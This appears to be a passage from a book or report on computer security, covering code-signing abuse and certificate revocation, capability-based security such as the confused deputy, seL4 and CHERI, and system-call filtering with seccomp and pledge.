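For *The Broken Shield* (2018), Kim, Kwon and colleagues checked certificate authorities' revocation lists every day for about five months in 2017. They found 254 newly revoked certificates that had been used to sign malware, and measured the delay between when antivirus companies could have known about the malware and when the certificate was revoked. The median delay was 38 days, but a few delays of several years raised the average to 171. Industry rules required authorities to revoke a certificate within seven days of hearing about the abuse, though some of the delay may have arisen because nobody told them. The figures exclude abused certificates that authorities had not revoked.

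Authorities can't revoke certificates for abuse that nobody has found. The researchers estimated how many they were missing with a method that biologists use to count wild animals. If one source knows of n₁ abused certificates, another knows of n₂, and p appear in both, the total is about

n₁ × n₂ / p

If one source contains 100 certificates, another contains 60, and 20 appear in both, the estimate is 300, although the two sources together contain only 140. For Symantec's data and VirusTotal, the method gave an estimate about 2.7 times the number of certificates in the two combined. The true number may be higher, because security companies share samples, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

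Even a prompt revocation may not reach the customer's computer. Like the browsers discussed earlier, Windows failed open when it couldn't get revocation information. The researchers found 788 certificates that didn't include an address for checking revocation, and 13 revocation lists that were never available during the study. One company had stopped reselling certificates and let the domain for its revocation list lapse, and the domain was for sale.

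Revocation doesn't seem to have improved since. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, examined 3.2 million signed malicious files, most of them from after 2017. Publicly trusted authorities issued 11,797 of the certificates that signed malware, and revoked only 18% of them. The rate in the 2017 study was 24%, but that sample was so small that the fall may not be real. About 91,000 of the files, or 40% of those with certificates from these authorities, still passed Windows's signature check. The researchers could establish how criminals obtained the certificate in only 536 of the 11,797 cases, so the study doesn't settle whether theft or fraud is more common.

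Some certificates can no longer be revoked. An authority normally signs its revocation lists with the same key that signed the certificates, and it may have to destroy that key when its own certificate expires. Windows still accepts programs timestamped before then, but the authority can't sign a new list. Zhao and colleagues call these "ghost certificates" and found that 39% of the unrevoked certificates met the conditions. Their number will grow, since every authority's certificate eventually expires. The researchers suggest that Windows should accept revocation lists signed with a separate key.

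A criminal who loses one certificate can also get another. After Sectigo revoked two certificates belonging to one group, the group obtained 16 more from Sectigo under false identities. Other criminals change a name slightly, such as by replacing a capital I with a lower-case l. Rogue Authority's *A font with no letters* (2026) describes a fake installer that carried an SSL.com certificate in the name of Myiesha Parish. SSL.com revoked the certificate, but the same program reappeared in December 2026 with another SSL.com certificate, in the name of Carman Tew.

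### Abuse of signing services

A publisher can leave its key with a commercial signing service, such as Microsoft's Artifact Signing, which signs files on request. Keeping the key inside the service makes it hard to steal, but an impostor can still sign up as a customer. In data ending in 2024, Zhao and colleagues found so little abuse of Microsoft's certificates that they thought the company might be especially good at preventing it.

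By May 2025, however, a criminal group that Microsoft (2026) calls Fox Tempest was using Artifact Signing to sign other criminals' malware for thousands of dollars. It obtained more than 1,000 certificates, very likely with stolen American and Canadian identities. One customer had the group sign a fake Microsoft Teams installer, then bought ads that sent people looking for Teams to a fake download page. The installer gave the customer remote access to victims' computers, and some victims also got ransomware. The Hacker News (2026) reports that attacks using the service compromised thousands of machines and networks before Microsoft seized the group's website in May 2026.

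Each of these certificates lasted only 72 hours. Short lifetimes work well for website certificates but do much less against malware, because a timestamp can keep a program's signature valid indefinitely. They do make revocation easier, since revoking a three-day certificate affects only files signed in those three days. Microsoft revoked more than 1,000 certificates, but the abuse continued. Rogue Authority's *A signed “photo” that installs Python* (2026) describes malware from November 2026 signed with another three-day certificate from Microsoft's service. Microsoft has revoked that certificate too.

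Attackers can also target the certificate authorities directly. Antipov (2026) reports in *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года* that hackers got into a system at DigiCert, a leading authority, through a screenshot in a support request and stole 75 signatures.

### Stuxnet, Bit9 and SolarWinds

Three well-known attacks exploited trust in publishers in different ways. Stuxnet, a worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and came to light in 2010, installed drivers signed with keys stolen from Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese chip companies. Many computers need Realtek's drivers, so even an administrator who approved publishers by name might have included Realtek. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras found that the certificate authority revoked the Realtek certificate from the date of the malware, which also invalidated genuine Realtek programs signed after that date.

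In the 2013 attack on Bit9, the company that made the allowlisting product Parity, intruders used one of the company's certificates to sign malware and then attacked three of its customers. Parity trusted software with Bit9's digital signature, so it let the malware run regardless of a customer's other rules. Bit9 admitted that it had not installed its own product on some of its computers, which had allowed the intruders to reach the certificate.

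The attackers who broke into SolarWinds got the company to sign their malicious code without stealing its key. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program for managing networks. The attackers, whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence, planted software on the system that built Orion. Whenever the system compiled Orion, the planted software swapped in a malicious source file. SolarWinds then signed the result and distributed it as an ordinary update from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the attackers went on to break into about 100 companies and nine US government agencies. The security company FireEye discovered the attack that December.

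The Orion update correctly passed every signature check because SolarWinds had signed it. A hash rule would have blocked Stuxnet's drivers, which no administrator had approved, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the Orion update. Administrators would have approved the update's hash because the update came from SolarWinds.

Genuine publishers had distributed tampered software before. Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software* mentions a signed but infected version of CCleaner, a popular computer-cleaning program. An earlier virus, Induc, infected programmers' tools for building software in the Delphi language, so their companies unknowingly signed and shipped infected programs. In a 2017 study, Kim and colleagues counted 93,016 infected computers, only 180 of which were used to build software.

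A genuine driver can be dangerous without any theft or tampering. In 2021 Dell disclosed flaws in a driver it had distributed since 2009. An intruder with administrator rights can install such a driver on a computer that never had it, exploit its flaws to control the kernel, and switch off security software. North Korean hackers did this with Dell's driver later that year. Revoking the publisher's certificate could also disable its other drivers, which is one reason Microsoft blocks flawed drivers individually.

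### Windows Baseline Security Mode

Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) announced in February that Windows would move towards running only properly signed apps, services and drivers by default. Users and administrators will be able to exempt particular apps. The plan, called Windows Baseline Security Mode, would replace default-allow with default-deny for unsigned programs on ordinary PCs. Microsoft promised to introduce it in phases but gave no dates.

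Microsoft has so far released a more modest feature for testing, which it introduced in November in *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026). According to Windows Forum's *Windows 11 Baseline Protection Preview* (2026), the feature combines seven security checks into one pass-or-fail result, and each app may decide how to respond. Claessens (2026), in *Vos applications Windows 11 pourront bientôt refuser de démarrer*, counts eight requirements and explains that software makers may block their own programs on a PC that fails. The February plan was instead for the computer to refuse unsigned apps. TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026) reports that a broader release isn't planned until 2027.

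The February plan should stop most malware at first, if Microsoft carries it out. In the Symantec records behind the 2017 study, only one malicious file in 67 had any signature. About 8% of the malware that Kozák and colleagues collected later had a correct signature. Proper checking would also catch copied signatures. Zhao and colleagues found that 82% of signed malware files had invalid signatures.

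But these figures date from when malware could usually run without a signature. If Windows blocked unsigned programs, many more malware authors would have a reason to buy certificates. Fox Tempest's prices might deter an amateur, but they are a small expense for a ransomware group that earns millions. An organisation that lists the publishers it trusts by name would be better protected, since a certificate in the name of Carman Tew would match none of its rules.

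The plan would not have stopped the SolarWinds update, and it would stop flawed drivers only with a blocklist. Signed interpreters are another gap. The fake photo from November installed a genuine, signed copy of Python and used it to run whatever code the attacker sent.

Wrongly blocking legitimate programs could be a serious problem too. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras examined 25 million cases where one program had installed or downloaded another, and both programs were signed in only 12% of them. More developers probably sign their software now, but a certificate is expensive for a hobbyist who gives a program away. Zhao and colleagues give the price of a one-year DigiCert certificate as $539, about what criminals were paying in 2017.

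If Windows often blocks harmless programs, people will get used to making exceptions, and attackers can exploit the habit. *Ce logiciel signé cache un malware et les victimes l’ajoutent aux exclusions* (Loupia, 2026) describes a Chinese wallpaper program with a hidden backdoor. Victims had told their antivirus software to ignore the program. Baseline Security Mode might have let it run without an exception, because it was signed.

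## Least authority and capability-based security

A valid digital signature or an approved hash gets a program past an allowlist, but neither limits what the program does once it runs. On a traditional desktop computer, a program can do nearly everything the user who started it can do. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) gives the example of Solitaire, which needs to draw in its own window, receive clicks and key presses, and perhaps save a game to a file. But it could also search the player's email and sell whatever it found without breaking any of the operating system's rules.

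Capability-based security extends default-deny to running programs. A program starts with no powers and can use only those that somebody has given it.

### Least privilege and least authority

Least privilege, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles from 1975, requires every program and user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also makes misuse easier to investigate. If only three of the 200 programs on a server can change the payroll file, an investigator only has to examine those three.

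A program can sometimes act through other programs, so a list of its privileges doesn't show everything it can do. Suppose a calendar program may not read the user's contacts file, but a mail program may, and sends the contacts to any program that requests them. Miller and Shapiro would say that the calendar lacks permission to read the file but has the authority to do so. Permission covers what a program may do directly, while authority also covers what it can do through other programs. Least authority means limiting both to what the present task needs. Miller and Shapiro consider it unclear which of the two Saltzer and Schroeder meant by "privilege".

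An intermediary can also reduce authority. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a file whose owner wants others to learn only the average of its values. The owner can write a program that returns the average, and let others use it but not open the file. Whether this works depends on how the program behaves, so nobody can judge it from the permissions alone.

### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its powers without being malicious or breaking into anything. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a "nearly true" case from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

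1. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.
2. The staff changed the compiler to record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To make this possible, they gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.
3. SYSX also held BILL, the file with the company's billing information.
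4. A user found out the name of this file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The user had no right to write to the file, but the compiler did, so the system agreed. The debugging output replaced the billing information.

The compiler is a confused deputy because it had some powers from the user and others from Tymshare, and had no way to tell the operating system which to use. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call such authority "ambient" because a program uses it without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens by itself for anyone entitled to enter, so nobody has to choose a key.

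Hardy considers several repairs. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but some users had a legitimate reason to put files there. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, so this repair would amount to a blocklist in the compiler that somebody would have to update whenever a new sensitive file appeared.

Applying least privilege to the compiler doesn't fully solve the problem either. If Tymshare had let it write only to STAT, the billing file would have been safe, but a user could still have named STAT as the output file and destroyed the statistics. The compiler needs permission to write to STAT to record statistics, but not to write a user's output there.

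Tymshare eventually added a system call (a request to the operating system's core) that let a program choose between its own powers and its user's. This worked for the compiler, but some programs needed more than two sets of powers, and some of those powers had nothing to do with files. By then, the rule for opening a file had grown to include 14 "ands" and "ors".

A capability is a token that both names an object and grants the right to use it. With capabilities, Tymshare would have given the compiler one token for writing to STAT, and each user would have supplied another for the debugging file. A user without the right to write to BILL would have had no token for it, and typing its name would have achieved nothing. A badly written compiler could still mix up its two tokens, and Miller and colleagues accept that no security model prevents bad programming. But the compiler's author would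 no longer have to foresee which file names are dangerous.

The same problem later affected websites. A browser attaches the user's login cookie to requests it sends to a bank. A malicious page could make the browser send the bank a payment request, and the bank would accept it because of the cookie. A common defence is to require a secret value that only the bank's own pages contain, which works somewhat like a capability. AI agents can also be confused deputies when they have their user's permissions and act on text from strangers.

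### How a program gets and passes on a capability

In 1966 Dennis and Van Horn, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the design from which later capability systems descend. The operating system keeps a list of capabilities for each running computation. Each entry points to an object, such as a file, and states what the computation may do with it. A word processor's list might contain:

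| Number | Object | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | letter.txt | read and write |
| 2 | dictionary | read |
| 3 | spelling checker | execute |

To save the letter, the word processor sends the operating system a request to write to item 1. It cannot request the payroll file, because no number on its list refers to that file. It also can't add an entry by itself, since only the operating system can change the list.

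A computation can pass its capabilities to another, which is called delegation. In Dennis and Van Horn's design, a computation can create a subordinate with its own capability list and grant it some of the creator's capabilities, with the same rights or fewer. The word processor could let the spelling checker read letter.txt but not write to it. It couldn't let the spelling checker write to the dictionary, because the word processor itself can only read that file. The creator can also remove a capability from the subordinate's list, with an instruction that Dennis and Van Horn named "ungrant". They wanted programmers to be able to test a faulty program without risking their other files.

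The design also lets a program call another that has powers the caller lacks. The called program runs with its own list, starts only at entry points its owner has chosen, and receives one extra capability from the caller. Tymshare's compiler needed this arrangement. Its own list would have included permission to write to STAT, and the user would have passed the capability for the debugging file with the call.

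### Capabilities compared with access-control lists

Miller and colleagues illustrate the difference from access-control lists with three users and three files (the names here are simplified):

| | passwords | notes | announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | – |
| Bob | read | – | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

An access-control list is a column of this table. The list for "notes" shows that Alice and Carol may write to the notes. A capability list is a row, so Bob's contains one capability to read the passwords and another to read the announcements. Since the rows and columns hold the same information, many researchers and textbook writers concluded that the two methods are equivalent. Miller and colleagues call this view the Equivalence Myth.

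They reply that the table shows who has access at one moment but not how programs ask for access or how the table changes. With access-control lists, a program names a file and the system looks up whether the program may use it. The name and the right can therefore come from different people, as they did at Tymshare. Permissions also change differently, because an owner usually controls the whole list for a file, whereas the holder of a capability can pass on that one capability.

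Access-control lists and capability systems also differ in practice in what counts as a user. People write access-control lists, so the entries usually name people or groups, and every program that Alice runs has Alice's rights. In a capability system, each running copy of a program can have its own set of rights. Two copies of the same PDF viewer could each have access to only one document.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this last difference is partly a matter of habit. Android, for example, gives each app its own user account, so its access-control lists can distinguish between apps that the same person runs. This is a large improvement on the desktop, but each app still has the same powers whichever document it opens.

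Access-control lists make it easier to find out who can open a file, because the answer is in one place. In a capability system, the administrator would have to search every program's list of capabilities, and might still miss access through intermediaries.

### Can capabilities be confined and revoked?

Critics have also argued that capability systems can't control how capabilities spread. In 1984 the computer scientist Earl Boebert described a system with a secret file and a public one. A program with secret clearance may read both but write only to the secret file, so that it can't leak secrets. A program with no clearance may write to the public file. In Boebert's attack, the uncleared program stores its write capability for the public file in that file. The cleared program reads the capability and uses it to copy secrets into the public file.

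Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if programs can store and read capabilities like ordinary data. KeyKOS, a capability system that Hardy helped design, and most related systems keep capabilities separate from data, so permission to read a file's text doesn't include permission to take capabilities from the file. Passing a capability to another program also requires a capability to communicate with that program, so a group of programs with no connection to the outside can't create one themselves.

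The objection does apply to systems in which a capability is just a secret number, unless the designers add other protection. For example, if a document is shared with "anyone with the link", whoever receives the link can forward it to anybody.

Even separating capabilities from data doesn't stop every leak. Two programs with no permitted connection may still be able to signal each other through the computer's timing. One might keep the processor busy to send a 1 and leave it idle to send a 0, while the other measures how fast its own work runs. Miller and Shapiro exclude such covert channels from their claims about confinement.

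Another objection is that nobody can take a capability back once a program holds it. Miller and colleagues concede that this is literally true in many systems but point to a method that David Redell described in 1974. Suppose that a mail program wants to let a PDF viewer read an attachment for an hour:

1. The mail program creates a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the attachment.
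2. It gives the viewer a capability for the forwarder and keeps the switch that turns the forwarder off.
3. The viewer uses the forwarder as if it were the attachment.
4. After an hour the mail program turns the forwarder off. The viewer still holds its capability, but the capability no longer leads anywhere.

If the viewer has passed its capability to a printing program, that program loses access at the same moment. An intermediary can also restrict access in other ways, such as by forwarding read requests but ignoring write requests.

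Redell's method makes it possible to revoke a capability, but only if the forwarder is in place before the capability is given. If the mail program gives the viewer a direct capability, it cannot insert a forwarder later. With an access-control list, an owner can delete a name at any time. Forwarders also make audits harder. Miller and Shapiro describe a proposal to give security officers a list of every program with permission to use a compromised object. The list would include the forwarder but not the viewer behind it. Neither forwarders nor access-control lists can recall a copy that the viewer has already made of the attachment's contents.

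Miller (2003), in *Notice of New Thread*, reported that the USENIX Security conference had rejected the paper. In a mailing-list exchange to which Frantz (2015) replied, Jerry Leichter praised the paper but thought it cheated by answering each complaint about capabilities with an extension to the model. This objection is weak when applied to the forwarder, which Miller and Shapiro show needs only features from the 1966 design. It is fairer when applied to the paper's comparison of the best capability designs with access-control lists as ordinary systems used them.

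### Predicting whether a right can leak

Before Alice gives Bob permission to read a file, she may want to know whether the permission could eventually reach someone else. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no method can answer this question for every possible system. Their result covers both access-control lists and capabilities, because it concerns the table of users and files from which both derive.

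In their model, a system has a fixed set of commands that change the table. A command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys users and files. For example, a sharing command might check that Alice owns a file and then add "read" to Bob's cell. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it into a cell that didn't have it before.

The proof shows that such a table can imitate any computer program. The proof uses a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one square at a time, according to fixed rules. Each square becomes a user in the table. A user's rights over itself record the symbol on its square and, if the machine is at that square, the machine's state. Each user owns the next, which keeps the squares in order.

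Suppose that one rule of the machine is "in state q, on reading X, write Y, move left and change to state p". If the machine is at the second square, the matching command does the following:

1. Check that user 1 owns user 2, and that user 2 has the rights q and X over itself.
2. Delete q and X from user 2's cell and add Y.
3. Add p to user 1's cell.

The machine's final state is also a right, and it appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. A method that could always predict leaks could therefore always predict whether a Turing machine will reach its final state, which is known to be impossible.

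In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found and corrected two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper, but the main result stands. One error was in a proof about systems whose commands each make a single change, and the other was in an argument about leaks of rights to a particular file.

Like Cohen's proof about virus detectors, the result rules out a method that works in every case, but not one that works for a particular system. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread it as showing that the question is never decidable. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in the same year as the result for which a computer can find the answer in time proportional to the system's size.

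A limit on the number of users and files also makes the question decidable, since a computer could try every possible table. But three users, three files and three rights already allow 2²⁷, or about 134 million, tables. Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem remains very hard in general even if no command can create anything new.

Designers of a capability system can often settle for a cautious check of whether any chain of capabilities connects a program to a file. If there is no chain, the program cannot get access by passing capabilities around, but if there is one, whether it can get access depends on how the programs along the chain behave.

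### seL4, Capsicum, CHERI and WebAssembly

The most thoroughly verified capability system is seL4, a small kernel on which developers can build a larger system. A program needs a capability for each kernel service or region of memory it uses. Heiser (2026) describes seL4 as the first operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code implements its specification. The seL4 Foundation reports that the company Proofcraft has now proved confidentiality for the version that runs on 64-bit Arm processors, which means that, under certain assumptions, the kernel prevents a program from learning information without authorisation. Earlier proofs cover unauthorised changes.

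These proofs don't yet cover leaks through timing. *Where are we with Time Protection* (Sison, 2026) describes ongoing work to verify seL4's defences against them. The proofs also don't prevent a designer from giving a program too many capabilities. Heiser notes that seL4 runs in security-critical and safety-critical systems but still presents practical difficulties. The seL4 Summit (2026) programme included a talk by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about products and systems it has been building on seL4 for several years.

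Capsicum adds capabilities to an existing operating system, FreeBSD, which has included it by default since 2014. A program opens the files it needs and then enters "capability mode". It can then use what it has already opened, or open files inside directories it already has open, but it can't reach the rest of the disk by name. The designers put tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic, into this mode by adding two lines of code. The tool could then no longer look up the names of other machines, because the lookup code needed to open files. Capsicum protects only programs whose developers have adapted them to use it. Linux developers received a version in 2014 but never adopted it.

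CHERI, from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, builds capabilities into the processor. An ordinary program refers to a place in memory by its address, which is a number. A CHERI program instead uses a capability, which contains the address and the limits of the memory the program may use with it. The program can narrow these limits but not widen them. If it overwrites the capability with ordinary data, the processor clears a hidden mark that shows the capability is valid, and the program can't use the result to access memory.

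Suppose a document reader sets aside 100 bytes for a title and a malicious document supplies 150. On an ordinary processor, the last 50 bytes may overwrite something important and let the attacker take control. On a CHERI processor, writing the 101st byte fails. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2020 that CHERI, together with other defences, would have stopped at least two thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019. CHERI would probably have caught the bad memory access behind the CrowdStrike outage, but the computers might well have crashed anyway, because CHERI doesn't keep a faulty program running.

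Arm produced a prototype CHERI processor, Morello, in 2022, and other companies have since developed small CHERI processors for embedded devices. Mainstream PCs and phones do not use CHERI. Manufacturers would need new processors, and developers would have to recompile their programs and sometimes change them. CHERI's capabilities also take up twice as much memory as ordinary 64-bit addresses.

WebAssembly is a format for programs that can run in a browser or on a server. A WebAssembly program can reach things outside its own memory only through functions that its host supplies. WASI, a standard set of such functions for files, clocks and networks, first appeared in 2019 and follows the capability model. If a user gives a photo-resizing program access to only the Photos folder, the program can open files there but not in the Documents folder next to it. This protection fails if a flaw in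 the host software lets the program escape, and it does little for a user who grants access to the whole disk to save time.

### Why mainstream systems adopted only part of the idea

Ordinary systems already have something close to capabilities, as two Unix commands for copying a file show. With "cp foo.txt bar.txt", the user gives the program two file names. The program has to open the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the command interpreter opens both files first and gives the program two file descriptors, which are numbers that refer to open files. The descriptors are nearly capabilities, and they are the only access the program needs to copy the file.

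But Unix still lets "cat" open any other file that its user can open, so the descriptors don't limit what it can do. Miller and Shapiro argue that operating systems need to remove this general access more than they need to add anything. Removing it would break the many existing programs that expect to find their settings, fonts and libraries by name, as happened to tcpdump on a small scale. Developers would have to repair these programs, while users would get most of the benefit but couldn't easily see it. Hardy also warned that systems that added capabilities to their older rules sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages.

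Speed and storage were probably smaller obstacles. Hardy had feared that capabilities would fill most of a computer's storage, but found that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. His employer sold KeyKOS, so this isn't an independent comparison.

Organisations also manage people more than they manage programs. Disabling one account is convenient when an employee leaves, and an auditor who asks who can read the payroll file expects a list of names. The literature hasn't helped win over newcomers either. Habitat Chronicles (2017) complained that nearly everything written about capabilities was very long, very old or tied to a particular language or system. The word "capabilities" also causes confusion, because Linux uses it for a fixed set of broad administrator powers. One of these lets a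 program change the owner of any file on the computer, as Miller and colleagues point out.

The file picker is the part that did reach ordinary users. When someone attaches a photo to a message on a website, the browser opens a window that lists the user's files, but the website can't read the list. Choosing a photo both identifies the file and gives the site access to that file alone. Apple's sandbox for Mac apps works similarly. The user chooses a file just as in an older program and doesn't have to answer a separate permission prompt.

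## Filtering system calls and sandboxing programs

Few programs were designed to run with capabilities, but a developer or administrator can still restrict an ordinary program. They usually do this by checking its system calls, the requests it must make to the kernel to open a file, contact another machine or start another program. Checking these calls covers nearly everything the program can do to the rest of the computer.

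Linux has more than 300 system calls and normally lets every program attempt all of them. Refusing the ones a program doesn't need limits what intruders can do if they take over the program. It also keeps them from reaching parts of the kernel, where a flaw in the code behind a single call can give them control of the whole machine.

MIT's lecture notes *System call interposition* (2025) give the example that motivated early work on the subject. In the 1990s, the Netscape browser opened PostScript documents in a viewer called Ghostscript. PostScript is a programming language, so the viewer was an interpreter, and a document could make it read and write other files or start programs.

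### How a seccomp filter decides

Linux's built-in tool for this is seccomp. A program, or whatever launches it, gives the kernel a filter, which is a short set of rules. Each time the program makes a system call, the kernel runs the filter on the number that identifies the call, the type of processor it was written for, and the call's arguments. The main possible outcomes are:

- carry out the call
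- carry out the call and log it
- refuse the call and return an error
- let another program decide
- kill the program

If a program has several filters, the kernel applies the strictest outcome. Any programs that the filtered program starts inherit its filters. A program can add filters but not remove them, so an intruder who takes it over can't loosen the restrictions.

A filter can refuse calls that its rules don't mention (an allowlist) or allow them (a blocklist). *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) describes allowlists as more robust because a blocklist doesn't cover calls that Linux adds later. In 2019, for example, Linux added io_uring, which lets a program put file and network operations in a queue that seccomp doesn't check. An older blocklist would have let programs use io_uring to get around its rules, whereas an older allowlist would have refused it.

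A seccomp filter can't read the program's memory. To open a file, a program passes the kernel the memory address where the file's name is stored, so a filter can stop the program from opening any files, but it can't allow one file and refuse another. It can distinguish opening a file to read from opening it to write, because the ordinary call for opening a file passes this as a number. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* says that filtering "isn't a sandbox" and describes seccomp as a tool for people who build sandboxes, which limit what a running program can reach.

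### Pledge

The operating system OpenBSD has a simpler tool called pledge. According to OpenBSD's *PLEDGE(2)*, pledge divides the system's functions into about three dozen groups. A developer adds a line declaring which groups the program will need from then on, and the others become unavailable. If the program tries to use a function from another group anyway, the kernel usually kills the program. The program can give up more groups later but can't get any back.

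An earlier version of OpenBSD's *pledge* manual says that the groups of system calls came from studying the way many programs worked. A developer using pledge can therefore name a few groups instead of listing dozens of calls, though the manual notes that choosing them still takes some study.

Pledge also lets the developer choose when a program gives up powers. The program can read its settings and open its connections, then make its pledge just before it handles anything risky. Seccomp allows this too, but Rossi and colleagues report that most programs in real use install a very permissive filter when they start and rarely tighten it. Seccomp's advantage is that an administrator can easily impose a filter on a program whose developer never thought about restricting it.

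### Restricting a document viewer

Suppose a PDF viewer needs to read documents and fonts and draw on the screen, but never needs to use the network, change a file or start another program. It first connects to the display system, then gives up the powers it no longer needs before it opens the document.

With seccomp, the developer would allow the viewer to manage its memory, use the files and connections it already has open, and open more files for reading only. With pledge, the developer would name the groups "stdio", which covers basic operations, and "rpath", which covers reading files. The developer could also expose only the document and the fonts by using unveil, a companion to pledge that limits which files the program can reach.

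Now suppose that a malicious document exploits a flaw and takes over the viewer:

| What the viewer tries to do | seccomp | pledge | pledge and unveil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a font | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Read the user's tax return | allowed | allowed | refused |
| Change the user's start-up script | refused | viewer killed | viewer killed |
| Contact the attacker's server | refused | viewer killed | viewer killed |

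Seccomp and pledge alone don't stop the document from reading the tax return, but they do block the obvious way to send it to the attacker. Since 2021, Linux has had Landlock, a tool similar to unveil. Capsicum would go further, because the viewer could receive the open document without being able to open other files by name.

The viewer's connection to the display is still a weak point. Under X11, the traditional Linux display system, a program can often send fake key presses to another program's window, including a window where the user types commands. The filter would allow this because the viewer needs the same connection to draw the page.

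The restrictions also wrongly deny some legitimate actions. For example, the viewer can't open a browser when a user clicks a web link in a document. The developer could have the viewer pass links to an unrestricted helper program, but a malicious document could then use the helper to open a web address that contains text from the tax return.

### Three ways to make the list

Writing a list of calls by hand is hard even for the program's own developers. Zeng, Xin and colleagues (2013), in *Tailored Application-specific System Call Tables*, point out that developers rarely make system calls directly and instead use library functions that make the calls for them. An update to the library can therefore break a list even if the program hasn't changed. In 2017, the standard C library on most Linux systems began opening files with a call named openat instead of open, and filters that allowed only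 open stopped programs from opening files.

Developers can instead run the program and record the calls it makes, for which seccomp has a logging option. Like audit mode for an application allowlist, this misses whatever is legitimate but rare. Suppose that a program makes a certain call in one run out of 1,000, such as when the disk is full. The chance that 500 test runs never include it is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

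If a filter's list of allowed system calls omits one that the program needs, the program will fail the first time it makes that call. Rossi and colleagues made lists for nine server programs by running each program's own tests, which covered an average of 79% of its code. The programs then passed the same tests with the filters on, but this is a weak check because the tests couldn't reveal a missing call that they had never triggered. *BEACON* (2025) tries to reduce such omissions by recording the calls that containers make in realistic environments.

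The third method is to analyse the program's code. A tool starts with the library functions the program uses, follows every function those could call, and lists every system call it reaches. This finds calls that the program rarely makes, but it also includes some that the program never makes. The main difficulty is that some function calls are determined only while the program is running, so a cautious tool includes the system calls of every function that could be called at that point. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) combines the two automatic methods by analysing the code first and then running the program to check the doubtful calls.

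If a program makes an unlisted call, Zeng and colleagues' design pauses the program and checks whether the addresses that direct its execution all point to genuine program code. If they do, it adds the call to the list. This avoids wrongly denying some calls, but an attacker can often build an attack from fragments of the program's own code. Such an attack could pass the check, and the system would permit the call from then on.

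### How much the lists remove

Zeng and colleagues analysed 134 Linux programs on a system with 337 system calls. None of the programs used more than 97 calls, and over 70% used fewer than 20. The researchers also collected 120 payloads, which are pieces of code that an attacker runs after taking over a program, and compared the calls they needed with those each program used. For about 80% of the programs, allowing only the calls the program used would have blocked at least 70% of the payloads, even if attackers had replaced blocked calls with equivalent ones. Much of this protection came from blocking a single call that starts another program. More than half of the payloads used it, but only about 15% of the programs did.

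These results make the method look better than it is, because 119 of the 134 programs were small utilities from two standard collections, such as tools for copying or listing files. Attackers are more interested in programs that accept connections from strangers, and those need more calls. The web server Apache used 79, and the mail server Sendmail used 97.

A filter can block more system calls in a container, since many containers run only one or two programs. Docker's default filter blocks only about 44 calls, because it has to suit almost any container. *From Hypervisor to Container* (Baviskar, R and Nath, 2026) reports that Confine, a tool that makes a separate list for each container, often disabled 145 or more calls in a test on 150 Docker images. This blocked the calls needed to exploit 51 known kernel flaws.

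A server also needs different calls at different times. It may have to open a network port when it starts, for example, but never again. Rossi and colleagues divided the work of their nine servers into four phases and compared each phase's list with a single list for the whole run. They tried two versions. In the first, a program could only lose calls as it went along, as with seccomp. In the second, each phase had its own list, so a program could regain calls when it moved to the next phase. The average reductions were:

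| Phase | Calls can only be lost | Separate list for each phase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting up | 0% | 35% |
| Waiting for connections | 12% | 48% |
| Serving requests | 21% | 22% |
| Shutting down | 76% | 76% |

The most dangerous phase is serving requests, when the server handles input from strangers. The server also does most of its work in this phase, so only about a fifth of the allowed calls can be removed. Even so, the shorter lists blocked an average of 98 more payloads per program, out of 535. This 28% increase implies a rise from about 66% of the payloads to 84%. For 17 of 45 known kernel flaws, they also protected more of the servers. But no list helped against a flaw in the call for writing data, because every server needs that call.

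The checks themselves are fast. In the same study, a simple system call took 166 nanoseconds without a filter and 217 with seccomp. The main obstacle is making the lists and keeping them up to date.

### Why early call checkers failed

Researchers built many system call checkers before seccomp, and attackers could get around most of them. In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) described mistakes that he and his colleagues had made with one checker, Janus. Some came from keeping a separate record of what the program was doing. Janus recorded what kind of network connection each file descriptor referred to, but they overlooked a call that could reassign descriptors, which could make the record wrong. Nobody noticed for several years, although experienced Unix programmers had written the code and other people had reviewed it.

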